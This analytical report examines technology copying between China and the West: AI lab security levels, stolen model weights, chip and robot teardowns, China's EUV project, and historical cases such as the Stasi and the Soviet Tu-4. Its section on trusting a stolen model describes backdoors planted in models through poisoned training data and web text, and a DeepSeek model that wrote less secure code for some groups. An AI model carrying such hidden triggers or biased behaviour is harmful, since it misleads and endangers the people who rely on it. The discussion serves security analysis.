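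| Level | Whom it should stop | Examples of measures to protect know-how |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Monitoring of important devices |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Screening new staff, and no personal devices for AI research |
| 4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hackers | Networks cut off from the internet, shielded rooms |
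| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the strongest states | No remote work, limits on travel, housing on site |

In June 2026 Attack Surface AI's *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the leading AI companies at roughly level 3, which isn't enough to stop a determined state. Anthropic said the security standard quoted by AI Lab Watch would protect its models from most attackers, but not from "state-sponsored programs that specifically target us". In April 2026 an unauthorised group reportedly used Mythos Preview, through access that Anthropic had given a contractor, on the day its limited release began. That is a much smaller loss than having the model's weights stolen.

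Level 5 is years away. Thiergart and colleagues belong to a task force that aims to make it possible by 2028 or 2029, and whose advisers include security officers at OpenAI and Anthropic. They are planning defenses against an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Today's AI chips aren't ready for that. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, rely partly on a separate processor to keep a model's memory private, and the makers of commercial chips don't claim to protect against someone who can physically tamper with them.

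Because model weights are so large, Thiergart and colleagues propose physically limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold them. At a limit of 1 MB a second, copying the 4-bit version of Kimi K3 would take about 16 days of continuous transfer, long enough for somebody to notice. A 1 MB research memo would take a second. A lab can therefore protect its weights better than its ideas. RAND's researchers point out that a person could pass on some of those ideas in a casual conversation.

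Much less is known about security at Chinese labs. Wiz's discovery suggests that DeepSeek's security was poor in early 2025, but DeepSeek was a fast-growing start-up then, and one open database is weak evidence about an industry nearly two years later. Mahmood cites reports that DeepSeek researchers have had to hand in their passports, which would make it harder for them to take their knowledge abroad. RAND's highest security levels call for strict vetting and travel limits, which American companies would probably need their government's help to impose. The Chinese state could do so much more easily, and a lab on the verge of AGI would be an obvious place to start.

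### Whether to trust a stolen model

A lab that received stolen weights couldn't assume the model was safe to use. The developer, or someone who had tampered with the training data, could have trained it to behave normally until a particular phrase or situation triggered different behavior. Mahmood cites an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in a model with 13 billion weights, and the number needed didn't grow with model size. In another case, a researcher planted a trigger in DeepSeek-R1 by editing public text online that he guessed the company would use for training.

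Some odd behaviour may not be deliberate. Lohn mentions research by the security firm CrowdStrike, which found that a DeepSeek model wrote less secure code when told it was working for Tibetans or Uyghurs. A buyer of the code would have the same problem whether or not anyone intended it.

Ordinary testing catches common faults but not rare ones. If a model misbehaves on one prompt in 1,000, then 3,000 random tests have a 95% chance of catching it. If it misbehaves on one in a million, the chance falls to 0.3%. A secret phrase that triggers the misbehavior would almost never come up by accident. Further training doesn't reliably remove a hidden trigger either, and researchers have found that trying to remove one can make it harder to detect.

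A stolen model is harder to verify than a published one. A spy service would have no checksum from the developer to check the file against, so it couldn't be sure it hadn't taken an early version or a decoy. If the company sold access to the model, a lab given the stolen copy could put the same questions to both and compare the answers. If the model was unreleased, the lab would have nothing to compare it with, except perhaps the company's own test results, if the spies had taken those too.

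Stolen documents could also be traps. RAND includes "canary traps", false information planted to expose leaks, among its level 4 measures. A wrong setting in a stolen recipe could ruin an expensive training run, so a careful lab would first test the recipe on a small model. Stolen data could be a trap too. Thiergart and colleagues say that no existing method reliably detects text planted by a sophisticated attacker, and that labs should isolate all outside data until software and people have checked it.

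The safest way to use a stolen model would be to keep it on machines with no outside connection and give it only work whose results someone can check. The lab could then train its own model on the checked answers and never deploy the stolen one. Yu and colleagues' student models didn't inherit their DeepSeek teacher's censorship, which is encouraging, but that test looked for one known bias rather than a deliberately hidden trap.

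A model's output gets harder to check as the model gets better. Software can verify a mathematical proof however clever its author was, but nobody has an equivalent test for a military plan or long strategic advice. Stolen weights would also soon be outdated, so the lab would be under pressure to cut its checks short. Aschenbrenner feared that China would skip safety precautions if it stole an automated researcher, and an American lab racing to catch up would be tempted to do the same.

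None of these examples involves a developer setting a trap for thieves in its own best model. Anthropic's routine for poisoning copycat models comes closest, but it targeted distillation. A developer might avoid such traps because it has to rely on the model too. But a lab with a stolen copy couldn't safely assume that, especially if it planned to use the model for government work.

### AI that finds software flaws

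AI models have become good at finding software flaws that hackers can exploit. Lohn told Congress's China commission in April that an AI from the company XBow had topped a leaderboard for reporting such flaws in 2025, and that Anthropic's work had uncovered thousands of flaws that had not yet been fixed. Anthropic's list of those flaws would also be valuable to a thief.

Lohn wasn't sure whether attackers or defenders would gain more from AI. Companies usually protect themselves with several layers of defence and accept that any one of them may fail. An AI attacker that keeps probing can find a way through all of them. Defenders can use the same AI to find and fix flaws first, but installing a fix on every computer is harder and slower than writing it, partly because some systems can't easily be shut down. A published fix may also show attackers where the flaw was. When Lohn testified, he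 thought the threat to defenders was still mostly hypothetical, but AI models have improved a good deal since then.

The United States currently has better hacking models than China. In tests by AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which came out five months earlier. AISI didn't take this as a sign that open-weight models would soon match the bigger jump that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. American spies therefore have an advantage in breaking into Chinese labs, but those labs now have little that American labs lack.

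If China got to AGI first, the Chinese company defending its files would probably have the advantage. It could use its own model to search its software for flaws and watch its network for intruders, while American spies would be using a weaker one. The spies might still succeed, because they need only one way in and people make mistakes that no software can fix. A Chinese breakthrough in robotics, the kind of surprise Stokes describes, wouldn't necessarily come with better hacking tools. In that case the United States might still have the stronger AI for breaking in, and the most valuable files might be the recordings used to train the robots.

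## Taking chips and robots apart

Anyone can buy a Huawei phone or a Unitree robot and take it apart, so this way of copying doesn't require spying. Specialist laboratories do this and sell their findings. From Chinese products, they have learned a lot about design but much less about how to make the products at the same cost.

### Opening a chip

A finished chip is a small piece of silicon, called a die, inside a protective package. Analysts remove the package, often with acid, and photograph the die, which may carry its designer's markings. They then cut through the die and examine the cut edge under an electron microscope. The transistors are at the bottom, with many layers of wiring above them. Analysts can also polish the layers away one by one and photograph each to trace the circuit.

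The measurements help identify the factory, because every manufacturing process has its own dimensions. One of the most useful is the pitch, the distance from the centre of one wire to the centre of the next. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* describes a longer version of this work, in which the Canadian firm measures the transistors and wiring closely enough to reconstruct the manufacturing steps.

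A teardown of Huawei's Mate 80 Pro Max phone settled months of argument about how its Kirin 9030 chip was made. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) reported in December that the chip came from N+3, the latest version of SMIC's "7 nm" process. The "7 nm" label refers to a generation of chipmaking, not a measurement. According to 3DTested, TechInsights analyst Rajesh Krishnamurthy wrote that N+3 was still well behind the 5 nm processes of TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea. He also expected it to have "significant yield challenges", meaning that many of the chips wouldn't work.

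*Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, June 2026) puts N+3's tightest wiring pitch at 32.5 nm, against 36 nm in Intel's newest processors. Ahmad and Wagner admit that this comparison is cherry-picked, since N+3 is only about as dense overall as TSMC's older N6 process. *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A* (James, 2026) puts N+3's density 38% behind Intel's.

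SMIC managed this without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the most advanced way of printing circuits. It uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, and physics limits how closely they can print lines in one exposure:

smallest pitch = wavelength ÷ (2 × numerical aperture)

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can collect. DUV light has a wavelength of 193 nm and the best DUV machines have an aperture of 1.35, so the closest line spacing they can print in one round is about 71 nm. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, and with the standard aperture of 0.33 the limit is about 20 nm. N+3's lines are less than half as far apart as the DUV limit, so SMIC has to pattern the same layer in several rounds. Each extra round costs money and adds another chance of ruining the chip.

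### What the photographs can't show

The yield is the share of dies that work. A simple formula estimates it from the number of defects and the size of the die:

yield = e^(−defects per square centimetre × area in square centimetres)

*Huawei нашла новый способ сделать SoC Kirin плотнее, не уменьшая транзисторы* (2026) describes images of Huawei's next phone chip, the Kirin 9050 Pro, published by the analysts Kurnal Insights. The images show two dies of about 121 square millimetres each, one on top of the other. The analysts think SMIC made the processing die on its N+3 process and the memory die on the older N+2. Stacking lets Huawei fit more into a chip without smaller transistors.

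If the factory averages half a defect per square centimetre, a die of that size would work 55% of the time, and a single die twice as large only 30%. Both dies in a stack have to work, and 55% of 55% is also 30%. Stacking therefore improves the yield only if the factory tests the dies before joining them, and the joining will spoil some too. The images can't show the yield, because only working chips are sold. Huawei uses the chip only in its top Pro Max and RS phones, which may mean it can't make many, but phone makers often keep their best chip for their most expensive models anyway.

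Huawei says the Kirin 9050 Pro contains no American-made components (Amir, 2026, *Huawei says its new smartphone chip is entirely free of any US-made*). A teardown can check the parts, but it can't identify every machine used to make them. SMIC developed its N+3 process with equipment it had bought before 2022, plus some Chinese tools.

More surprisingly, teardowns of Huawei's AI chips revealed foreign components. TechInsights announced in August 2025 that it had finished its first analyses of the Ascend 910C, then Huawei's leading AI chip. In October, Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported that TSMC had made the dies in several samples. The high-bandwidth memory was an older type from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. GMX's *Huawei 'powered top AI chips with tech from Samsung'* identifies it as HBM2E, probably from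 a stockpile.

The microscope showed who made the parts in those samples but not how many Huawei had. People in the industry told the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that TSMC had produced more than 2 million of the dies and that Huawei had them all, according to TrendForce. That would be enough for a million 910Cs, which use two each. SMIC makes the current Ascend 950PR on its N+3 process, and Tom's Hardware says that SMIC gets substantially fewer good dies from each wafer than TSMC does.

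Taking Chinese chips apart is mostly useful to the West as intelligence. Nvidia doesn't need to copy an Ascend chip that is years behind its own, but a government that restricts chip sales learns a lot from finding TSMC-made components inside one.

### Opening a humanoid robot

A robot is easier to take apart than a chip. An engineer can unscrew the covers, look up the markings on the chips and sensors, cut open a motor, test how much the arms can carry and ask suppliers what each part costs. The robot's storage also holds much of the software that controls it.

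Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, took apart Unitree's G1, a humanoid with up to 43 joints. He found the main circuit board behind the chest plate. It holds a Chinese Rockchip RK3588 processor, memory from SK Hynix and the circuits that power the motors. The robot also has a depth camera from the RealSense line, which Intel developed. All of these are ordinary commercial parts.

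The software was more distinctive. One master program starts and supervises 22 others, which keep the robot balanced, move its arms, handle speech and install updates. The main movement controller used about one and a half of the processor's eight cores. Unitree had encrypted the configuration files in layers, and Mayoral-Vilches couldn't break one tied to each robot's hardware. He called the protection probably the most elaborate he knew of in a commercial robot. Yet the robot used a version of ROS 2, a widely used robotics toolkit, whose support had ended in May 2023.

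His most troubling finding was that the G1 kept connections open to outside servers and sent them information about its condition every 300 seconds, without asking or telling the user. According to the study, the data included sound, images, maps of the surroundings and the state of the motors. Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, which sells robot security, but the findings are specific enough for others to check. They also matter to a firm that buys a Chinese robot to study it, because the robot may be sending out data about the laboratory.

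### What a G1 costs to make

Two groups have priced the G1's parts. Wallstreetcn (2026) reported in April that the Chinese brokerage China Post Securities had taken apart the base model. *China's Unitree Will Dominate Global Robotics* (Knuhtsen, Ciminelli and Rintamaki, 2026), published in June, gives an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis, probably for a more expensive version that Unitree sells to researchers.

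| | China Post Securities | SemiAnalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of parts | 41,574 yuan (about $5,900) | $8,976 |
| Selling price | 85,000 yuan (about $12,000) | $27,300 |
| Parts as a share of the price | 49% | 33% |
| Unitree's main strength | Software that controls movement | Motors, gearboxes and fast redesign |

The base model's margin would be 51% based on the cost of parts alone, but the brokerage estimates 40.7%, presumably because it includes other costs. It estimates a margin of up to 66.7% for the research version, almost exactly SemiAnalysis's figure.

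The disagreement in the last row bears on how easily the robot could be copied. The brokerage found no high barriers in the hardware, and Shin (2026) reports that the cameras, main chip and lidar (a laser distance sensor) were products anyone could buy. Knuhtsen and colleagues say that Unitree develops its own lidar and depth cameras, which doesn't match the teardowns, at least for the models they covered. Knuhtsen and colleagues base their case mainly on the motors and gearboxes, which make up 50% to 70% of the cost of a humanoid's parts.

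Most robot arms use a small motor with a large gearbox. Unitree uses a large motor with a small gearbox. The difference affects how hard the motor has to work:

motor's twisting force = twisting force at the joint ÷ (gear ratio × efficiency)

Holding a 5 kg box half a metre from the shoulder takes about 24.5 newton-metres of torque. With a 100:1 gearbox that is 85% efficient, the motor has to supply 0.29 newton-metres. With a 20:1 gearbox like Unitree's, at 95% efficiency, it has to supply 1.29, about 4.5 times as much. Current rises in proportion to torque, and heat rises with the square of the current, so the same motor would produce about 20 times as much heat. A bigger motor would reduce the extra heat but not eliminate it.

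The first G1s did overheat. They could hold 2 or 3 kg with bent arms for two or three minutes and then needed about half an hour to cool. Unitree kept the cheap gearbox and improved the motors, apparently by smoothing their magnetic pull and packing in more copper wire. In October 2025 it also added cooling around the pelvis, which hardly anyone noticed. By June 2026 the G1 could carry 5 kg for 10 to 15 minutes.

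A teardown describes one batch on one date. A company that exactly copied an early Unitree G1 would have reproduced its overheating, and Unitree would have been selling a better robot by the time the company had a factory running.

### China's attempt to copy an EUV machine

China is trying to copy the West's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, and no Western company is known to have tried to copy a Chinese machine as difficult as these. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells them. They fire lasers at droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second, which creates a plasma at around 200,000 degrees Celsius. The plasma gives off EUV light, which is focused onto the silicon by mirrors that take months to make. ASML says it has never sold an EUV machine to a customer in China.

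Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV lithography machine in early 2025. The machine produced EUV light but hadn't made a working chip. The account relies on anonymous sources, two of whom had direct knowledge of the project. They said the team included former ASML engineers working under false names, and that reverse engineering the machine would have been nearly impossible without them. Huawei was coordinating companies and state institutes with thousands of engineers between them.

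The project bought parts from older ASML machines on the second-hand market and used restricted components from Nikon and Canon in Japan. About 100 recent graduates took parts apart and reassembled them while cameras filmed their desks, and those who succeeded got bonuses. But the prototype was many times larger than ASML's machine, and the team struggled to get mirrors and lenses as good as those from Zeiss, ASML's German supplier. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

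ASML built its first EUV prototype in 2001, but its machines didn't produce commercial chips until 2019. If China gets working chips from its prototype in 2030, it will have taken five years. The comparison overstates China's speed, because a working chip is a much lower bar than a commercial one. Still, copying has probably saved time. Jeff Koch, a SemiAnalysis analyst who used to work at ASML, told Reuters that China has the advantage of knowing that commercial EUV is possible.

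In the year since, public evidence has shown slower progress than the Reuters story suggested. The Korea Herald's *Why China's EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade* quotes Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University, who thought a single demonstration was possible but a mass-production machine was unlikely within ten years. An EUV factory also needs special masks, protective films, light-sensitive chemicals and the know-how to keep particles out of the hydrogen inside the machine. Nikon and Canon, which once dominated lithography, never mastered EUV.

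In June 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, reportedly asked ASML whether one of its EUV machines might have reached China, according to Verdict's *ASML asserts compliance with China export controls on EUV machines*. ASML denied it. A machine might help China less than Lutnick feared. Liu (2026), in *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality*, notes that the machine weighs about 180 tonnes and needs extensive installation, calibration and servicing, which ASML wouldn't provide.

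In August, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) still described the EUV prototype as having made no chips. China had made more progress with DUV. Aishengna, a state-owned company in Shanghai, had begun producing DUV machines that shine light through a layer of water to print finer lines, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*. The first machines still needed testing, and the company planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, while ASML makes 130 a year. Chinese factories already had an estimated 343 machines of this type, according to Segye Ilbo's *美 제재 중인데… ASML은 어떻게 중국 매출을 2배로 불렸을까?*. Replacing them at 20 a year would take about 17 years.

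The latest announcement came in October, when a start-up called Langdao Silex exhibited a prototype EUV light source, switched off. The company says that it makes more than 15 watts of EUV light and that 90% of its components are Chinese. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* compares this output with the 125 to 150 watts of an early generation of ASML machines, which still wasn't enough for mass production. The comparison is generous to Langdao Silex, because ASML measures the light after its mirrors have collected it, while Langdao Silex seems to measure it at the plasma. Its 1,000-watt laser turns just over 2% of its power into EUV, or about 20 watts, so 15 could hardly be left after the mirrors.

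Ahn suspects that China publicises such prototypes partly to persuade Washington that export controls are pointless (Jo, 2026, *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*). ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, also said in October that China had a very long way to go. Both have a point, though Fouquet wants to keep selling DUV machines in China and has told Washington's critics that Chinese customers have little reason to build their own while they can buy ASML's.

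### Matching a Chinese humanoid

Unitree's G1 robot is much easier to copy than an EUV machine. No single supplier controls an irreplaceable part, and many factories can cut the robot's gears on standard equipment. A competent Western firm could probably build something close to a G1 within a year or two, but matching its price would be much harder.

Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that robot parts can cost 20% to 40% less in China than in the West. A Western firm that bought every part of its G1 copy at home would therefore pay about $11,200 to $15,000 for parts that cost Unitree $8,976. The copy's parts could cost even more, because Unitree's own motors can cost as little as 30% to 40% of Western equivalents. If the same were true of its gearboxes, and motors and gearboxes together made up 60% of Unitree's parts cost, the copy's parts would cost about $20,500. SemiAnalysis has heard of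 Unitree selling complete G1s for well under $20,000.

The copier could buy its parts in China, as most American robotics start-ups and Tesla already do. That would remove much of the difference, but Unitree would still buy in larger quantities and make its own motors. Unitree told the Shanghai Stock Exchange that growing production had given it bargaining power over suppliers. A firm that depended on Chinese parts would also be vulnerable if Beijing restricted their export.

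A Western company that copied a Unitree robot might also be too slow to keep up. Unitree can get a sample of a redesigned motor and gearbox within weeks, partly because its suppliers are a few hours away by train. A Western company may need more than three months to develop its own. If both kept improving their robots, Unitree could go through several versions while the copier tested one.

Knowing how a part works doesn't guarantee quality either, as Chinese companies have found. The precise, high-ratio gearboxes that many other robots use take about 13 manufacturing steps, including hours of heat treatment. Leaderdrive, a Chinese supplier, sometimes charges a third as much as Harmonic Drive, the established leader, but after more than 20 years many buyers still think its gearboxes are less reliable.

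A Western firm would probably do better to take particular ideas from the G1, such as the way Unitree winds its motors, than to clone it. An exact copy would cost more to make than the original and have the same weaknesses. The G1 still needs five to ten minutes' rest after each stint of work, and people operate most of those in workplaces by remote control. Agility Robotics, an American rival, has better software for connecting its robots to a warehouse's systems.

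If China's breakthrough came in the AI that controls robots, buying a robot might not be enough to copy it. The G1 stores its movement software on board, where Mayoral-Vilches could study it, but its chat program already connects to an outside server. A maker with a much better controller could run the most valuable part in a data centre and leave only the fast reflexes on the robot.

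## How much copying has closed technology gaps before

A copy starts to go out of date at once because the maker of the original keeps improving it. Whether copying closes a gap therefore depends on how much the follower can copy and how fast each side advances on its own. Economists have combined these factors in simple models since the 1960s. Nelson and Phelps (1965), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion and Economic Growth*, proposed that countries adopt technology faster the further they are behind the frontier and the better educated their people are.

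### A simple model of catching up

Call the leader's yearly gain on some index of capability a, the follower's yearly gain from its own research b, and the share of the gap that copying removes each year c. Then:

change in the gap each year = a − b − (c × gap)

The follower loses a − b points a year in research, and copying wins back more points as the gap widens. The gap stops changing when the two balance:

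settled gap = (a − b) ÷ c

If the leader gains 15 points a year from its own research and the follower gains 9, the gap settles at 6 points when the copying rate c is 1 and at 3 points when c is 2. The rate can exceed 1 because copying acts continuously on whatever gap is left. If both sides stopped their own research, copying would shrink the gap by 63% in a year at c = 1 and by 86% at c = 2.

The leader's 15 points a year and the 6-point gap are close to Epoch AI's figures for American and Chinese language models this year.

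A single theft closes the gap only temporarily. A follower that steals everything today and copies nothing afterwards will be 6 points behind again in a year. If it goes back to ordinary copying at c = 1, the gap reopens more slowly, to 3.8 points after one year and 5.2 after two.

In this model, copying alone never fully closes the gap, because the follower has less to copy as it catches up. The follower draws level only if its own research is as fast as the leader's. Raising the follower's own pace from 9 to 12 points a year narrows the long-run gap to 3 points, as does doubling the rate of copying.

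The size of a gap also doesn't show how the follower keeps up. A follower that gains 3 points a year on its own and copies at c = 2 would be 6 points behind, and so would one that gains 9 and copies at c = 1. China's lag therefore can't settle whether distillation is the core of its strategy. The two followers' gaps would differ only if the copying stopped. The first would then fall further behind by 12 points a year and the second by 6.

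### What spying did for East German industry

The best measurement of state espionage comes from East Germany, whose secret police, the Stasi, kept an electronic record of the technical information its informants sent from the West. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017) used keywords to match 151,627 pieces of this information to 16 industries. Two-thirds of them concerned computers, electronics and office machines.

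They then tested whether the productivity gap with West Germany narrowed more in industries that had received more secrets, over successive three-year periods and after allowing for patents and the initial gap. They measured total factor productivity, which is how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and equipment.

Glitz and Meyersson (2020) estimated that without industrial espionage, East German productivity relative to the West's would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) puts the gain at roughly €10 billion a year. A 2017 draft of Glitz and Meyersson's paper found an effect less than half as large, so the estimate depends a good deal on the method.

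There are good reasons to think the spying caused the gain. Informants might have sent more when West German industry was inventing more, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only the variation that came from informants already in place in 1970, and again using informants who stopped reporting. Both methods gave larger effects. The researchers also found no clear link between East German spying and the gaps between West Germany and 18 other rich countries, which didn't receive the Stasi's information.

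Even so, the spies closed only a small part of the gap. By the draft's figures, East German industry was about 35% as productive as West German industry in 1989, and the published estimate implies that it would have been about 30% as productive without espionage. In electronics, where the Stasi concentrated its effort, the gap still widened. West Germany was 4.8 times as productive in 1972 and 5.2 times in 1989, and the draft estimates that the 1989 figure would have been 6.6 without the spying.

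Most of the benefit came from a few items. The Stasi graded much of what it received, and the items with the top grade, under 3% of those graded, had by far the largest effect. In the quarter of cases where East Germany was technologically closest to the West, a given amount of information produced three times as much benefit as in the next quarter. In the quarter where it was furthest behind, the information had no clear effect. Glitz and Meyersson attribute this to "absorptive capacity", a follower's ability to understand and use outside knowledge.

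Industries that received more of the Stasi's stolen secrets later filed fewer patents. In the catch-up model, that means copying lowers b, the follower's own pace. If a follower doubles c from 1 to 2 and keeps its own pace at 9 points a year, the gap settles at 3 points. If its pace slips to 6, the gap settles at 4.5, and if it slips to 3, the gap stays at 6 and the extra copying has gained nothing. The historian Kristie Macrakis judged the programme a failure, partly because copying slowed East Germany's own progress. Glitz and Meyersson count it a success overall, and their estimates support that for the period they measured. They leave open whether dependence on stolen technology hurt East German firms after reunification.

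The Stasi was also slow by the standards of AI. In November 1986 the head of the optics firm Carl Zeiss Jena asked it for documents and samples of the 1-megabit memory chip. The Stasi made deliveries between May and September 1988, but according to the records it only partly met the request. The 18-month wait for the first delivery is more than twice the lag of the best Chinese models today.

### Copying a bomber and copying IBM

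The Soviet Union reverse-engineered the American B-29 bomber after three of the planes made emergency landings near Vladivostok in 1944. Stalin kept them, and in June 1945 he ordered an exact copy within two years. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Made in the U.S.S.R*, engineers dismantled one aircraft, kept another for reference and flew the third. They analysed some 105,000 parts, made 40,000 drawings and called on more than 900 factories and institutes. The copy, the Tu-4, first flew in May 1947.

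The engineers had to adapt as well as copy. Soviet plants couldn't make aluminium sheet in the American thickness of a sixteenth of an inch, so the designers chose a different thickness for each part and still came within 1% of the B-29's weight. They couldn't make the tyres, so agents bought some abroad as war surplus. The engine was easier because Soviet factories had spent years building the same American company's engines under licence, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009) explains. The Soviet Union had led the world in large bombers in the 1930s and was a few years behind when it copied the B-29.

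By the time the Tu-4 was in full service, in 1948 and 1949, the B-29 had been in combat for four or five years and jets were about to make both obsolete. Stalin had also cancelled a bomber that the designer Andrei Tupolev believed could beat the B-29 on range and payload, though that project was running late. According to both magazines, the lasting benefit was to the factories, which had to master new materials, electronics and production methods. Copying the B-29 closed the gap once, and it also made Soviet industry better at designing its own aircraft.

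The attempt to copy IBM's computers went worse, although the copiers had more material to study. From the late 1960s the Soviet Union and its allies built a family of machines called Ryad. *The Soviet Bloc's United System of Computers* (1978) calls Ryad "effectively a reverse engineering" of IBM's System/360, which had gone into production in the mid-1960s. IBM published much of its technical information, and the Soviet Union legally owned some IBM machines.

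The CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* (1973) judged the project at least three years late. The Soviets had apparently hoped to make 3,000 to 5,000 machines a year by 1975, but the agency expected a few hundred. One model cost about $1.24 million at the official exchange rate, while its rough IBM equivalent cost $250,000. The agency thought that having IBM machines to inspect had probably made the prototype easier to build, but had not reduced the work of getting from the laboratory to mass production.

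The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980) put the machines about seven years behind Western ones in the mid-1970s. Western experts thought that duplicating IBM's operating systems had taken about as long as IBM took to write them. IBM had written its lowest-level code for its own circuits, and the code was practically useless on Soviet circuits that ran at different speeds. Young programmers hated the tedious work of translating someone else's software, and it was hard to learn from documents how to integrate and test a large system.

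The agency also expected the lag to grow. In 1980 it forecast that the Soviet bloc would be using machines in the late 1980s like those the West had in the early 1970s, because copying IBM had committed the bloc to waiting for IBM's next design. The agency couldn't know, though, how much Soviet industry would improve.

Some Soviet allies did much better than others with the same IBM design. Hungarian engineers failed to run an IBM program on one of the smaller Ryad machines, while the East German model ran an unmodified IBM operating system without trouble. East Germany had more experience building good computers, so it got more out of the same documents.

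### The knowledge nobody wrote down

The largest early Ryad machines had circuit boards with 12 layers, while American designers typically used no more than four for boards of that kind. The CIA suspected that Soviet engineers had read the many Western articles praising multilayer boards but hadn't noticed that American engineers were losing enthusiasm for them because too many came out faulty. Companies seldom publish articles about things they have given up, but anyone working in the American industry could have told the Soviet designers about the problem.

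This is tacit knowledge, and it slows copying partly because the people who have it may not realise that it matters. A copier finds out what is missing only when something fails, and then has to work out why. The most reliable remedy has been to recruit people who have the knowledge. Glitz and Meyersson quote a history of American industry in which spies in Britain around 1800 looked for both the new machines and workers who could run them. China's EUV project hired former ASML engineers for the same reason.

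Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that copying military technology has become much harder over time. Before the First World War, Germany could build a battleship comparable to Britain's Dreadnought. China has had far more trouble matching American stealth fighters, despite open trade, foreign investment and large-scale hacking. In Gady's 2019 interview, *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way to Military Technological Superiority*, they explain that a fatal mistake can be as small as impurities in a turbine blade, a slightly loose fastener, or the wrong water for rinsing a weld. Knowledge of how to avoid such mistakes is spread across thousands of people, and stolen blueprints may omit it or already be out of date.

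Jet engines are their best example. China had been working on fighter engines since the 1980s and had spent more than $20 billion on them in a decade, but Mauro Gilli said in 2019 that its most advanced ones were still exploding in ground tests. An article by the pair on War on the Rocks quotes the former US defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors as saying that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen."

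But stealth fighters are among the hardest things to make. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) objects that many of the weapons that matter are much easier to master. Drones count against the Gillis' general outlook. In the 2019 interview, Mauro Gilli thought events had confirmed their doubts that drones were cheap and easy to build and would spread quickly. Since then, both sides in Ukraine have built huge numbers of cheap drones, many from commercial parts. How hard a technology is to copy depends on how much of the knowledge behind it is tacit, which varies widely.

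### Whether AI is easier to copy

Copying a finished AI model takes less tacit knowledge than copying any of these machines. The Tu-4 took two years and differed slightly from the B-29. A one-gigabit-per-second office connection can copy the files of DeepSeek's V3 in about an hour and a half, and every number in the copy is identical. A lab with the chips to run the model can immediately close the whole gap with that version.

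Making the next model is more like building the Ryad, because it depends on the developers' tacit knowledge. DeepSeek also failed to train a model on Huawei's chips, much as the Soviets failed to run IBM's lowest-level code on circuits it wasn't designed for.

The case of DeepSeek-R1 falls between those of the bomber and the jet engine, since outsiders copied its main idea within days but hadn't rebuilt the whole model months later. DeepSeek's paper helped them more than the weights did. The CIA similarly judged that IBM's technical information had helped the Ryad project more than studying actual IBM machines had.

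AI labs can rebuild tacit knowledge much faster than aircraft engineers because their experiments are quicker. A team can try a doubtful training method on a small model, see the result within days and try again, while an engine maker has to cast new blades and run the engine until it breaks. Some faults appear only in very large models, though, and finding those takes a lot of computing power. A well-equipped lab could probably recover a missing training recipe in months, where fighter engines have taken decades, but it would have to use its own chips and staff time.

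### Western labs as the follower

Most followers in these cases were poorer than the leader and behind it in nearly everything. A Western lab that China had overtaken would have more compute than its Chinese rival, excellent researchers, and models only months behind. East Germany's experience suggests that a follower that close gains the most from stealing, though the comparison isn't exact because even East Germany's best industries were usually well behind West Germany's.

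Suppose a Chinese company makes a discovery that puts it 6 points ahead of the American labs, and then gains 15 points a year. With more chips, the American labs might gain 17 points a year. The table shows how long they would take to catch up.

| How much the Americans copy | Time to catch up |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 years |
| c = 1 | 17 months |
| c = 2 | 12 months |

Copying saves a lot of time here, and it works because the follower's own research is already faster. If both sides advanced at the same pace, the gap would stay at 6 points without copying, but copying at c = 1 would cut it to 2.2 points after one year and 0.8 after two.

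The assumption that the Americans would be faster may be wrong. If labs with ten times the compute had missed the discovery, compute evidently wasn't what mattered. An idea would be easy to copy, but if the lead came from years of data recorded by robots in Chinese factories, Western firms would be much more like the Soviet computer industry, with more expensive parts, less experience and more distant suppliers.

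In some of these cases, copying displaced a country's own work. Stalin cancelled a Soviet design in favor of the copy, and East German planners substituted stolen secrets for research. Competing American companies would be less likely to make that mistake on their own, but the government could cause it by using most of the country's chips to run and adapt a stolen Chinese system while American developers waited for computing time.

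### When a lead feeds itself

The model assumes that copying always works better when there is more to copy, but East Germany's weakest industries suggest otherwise. If a follower's engineers can absorb only 5 points of technology a year, however much its spies bring them, and its weaker research sets it back 6 points a year, the gap keeps widening by a point a year. A Western lab only months behind is probably far from reaching that limit on absorption.

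Compounding is the more serious problem. If AI does a good part of the research on its own successors, the side with the better AI also advances faster. Let the leader's pace rise by s points a year for every point of its lead:

settled gap = (a − b) ÷ (c − s)

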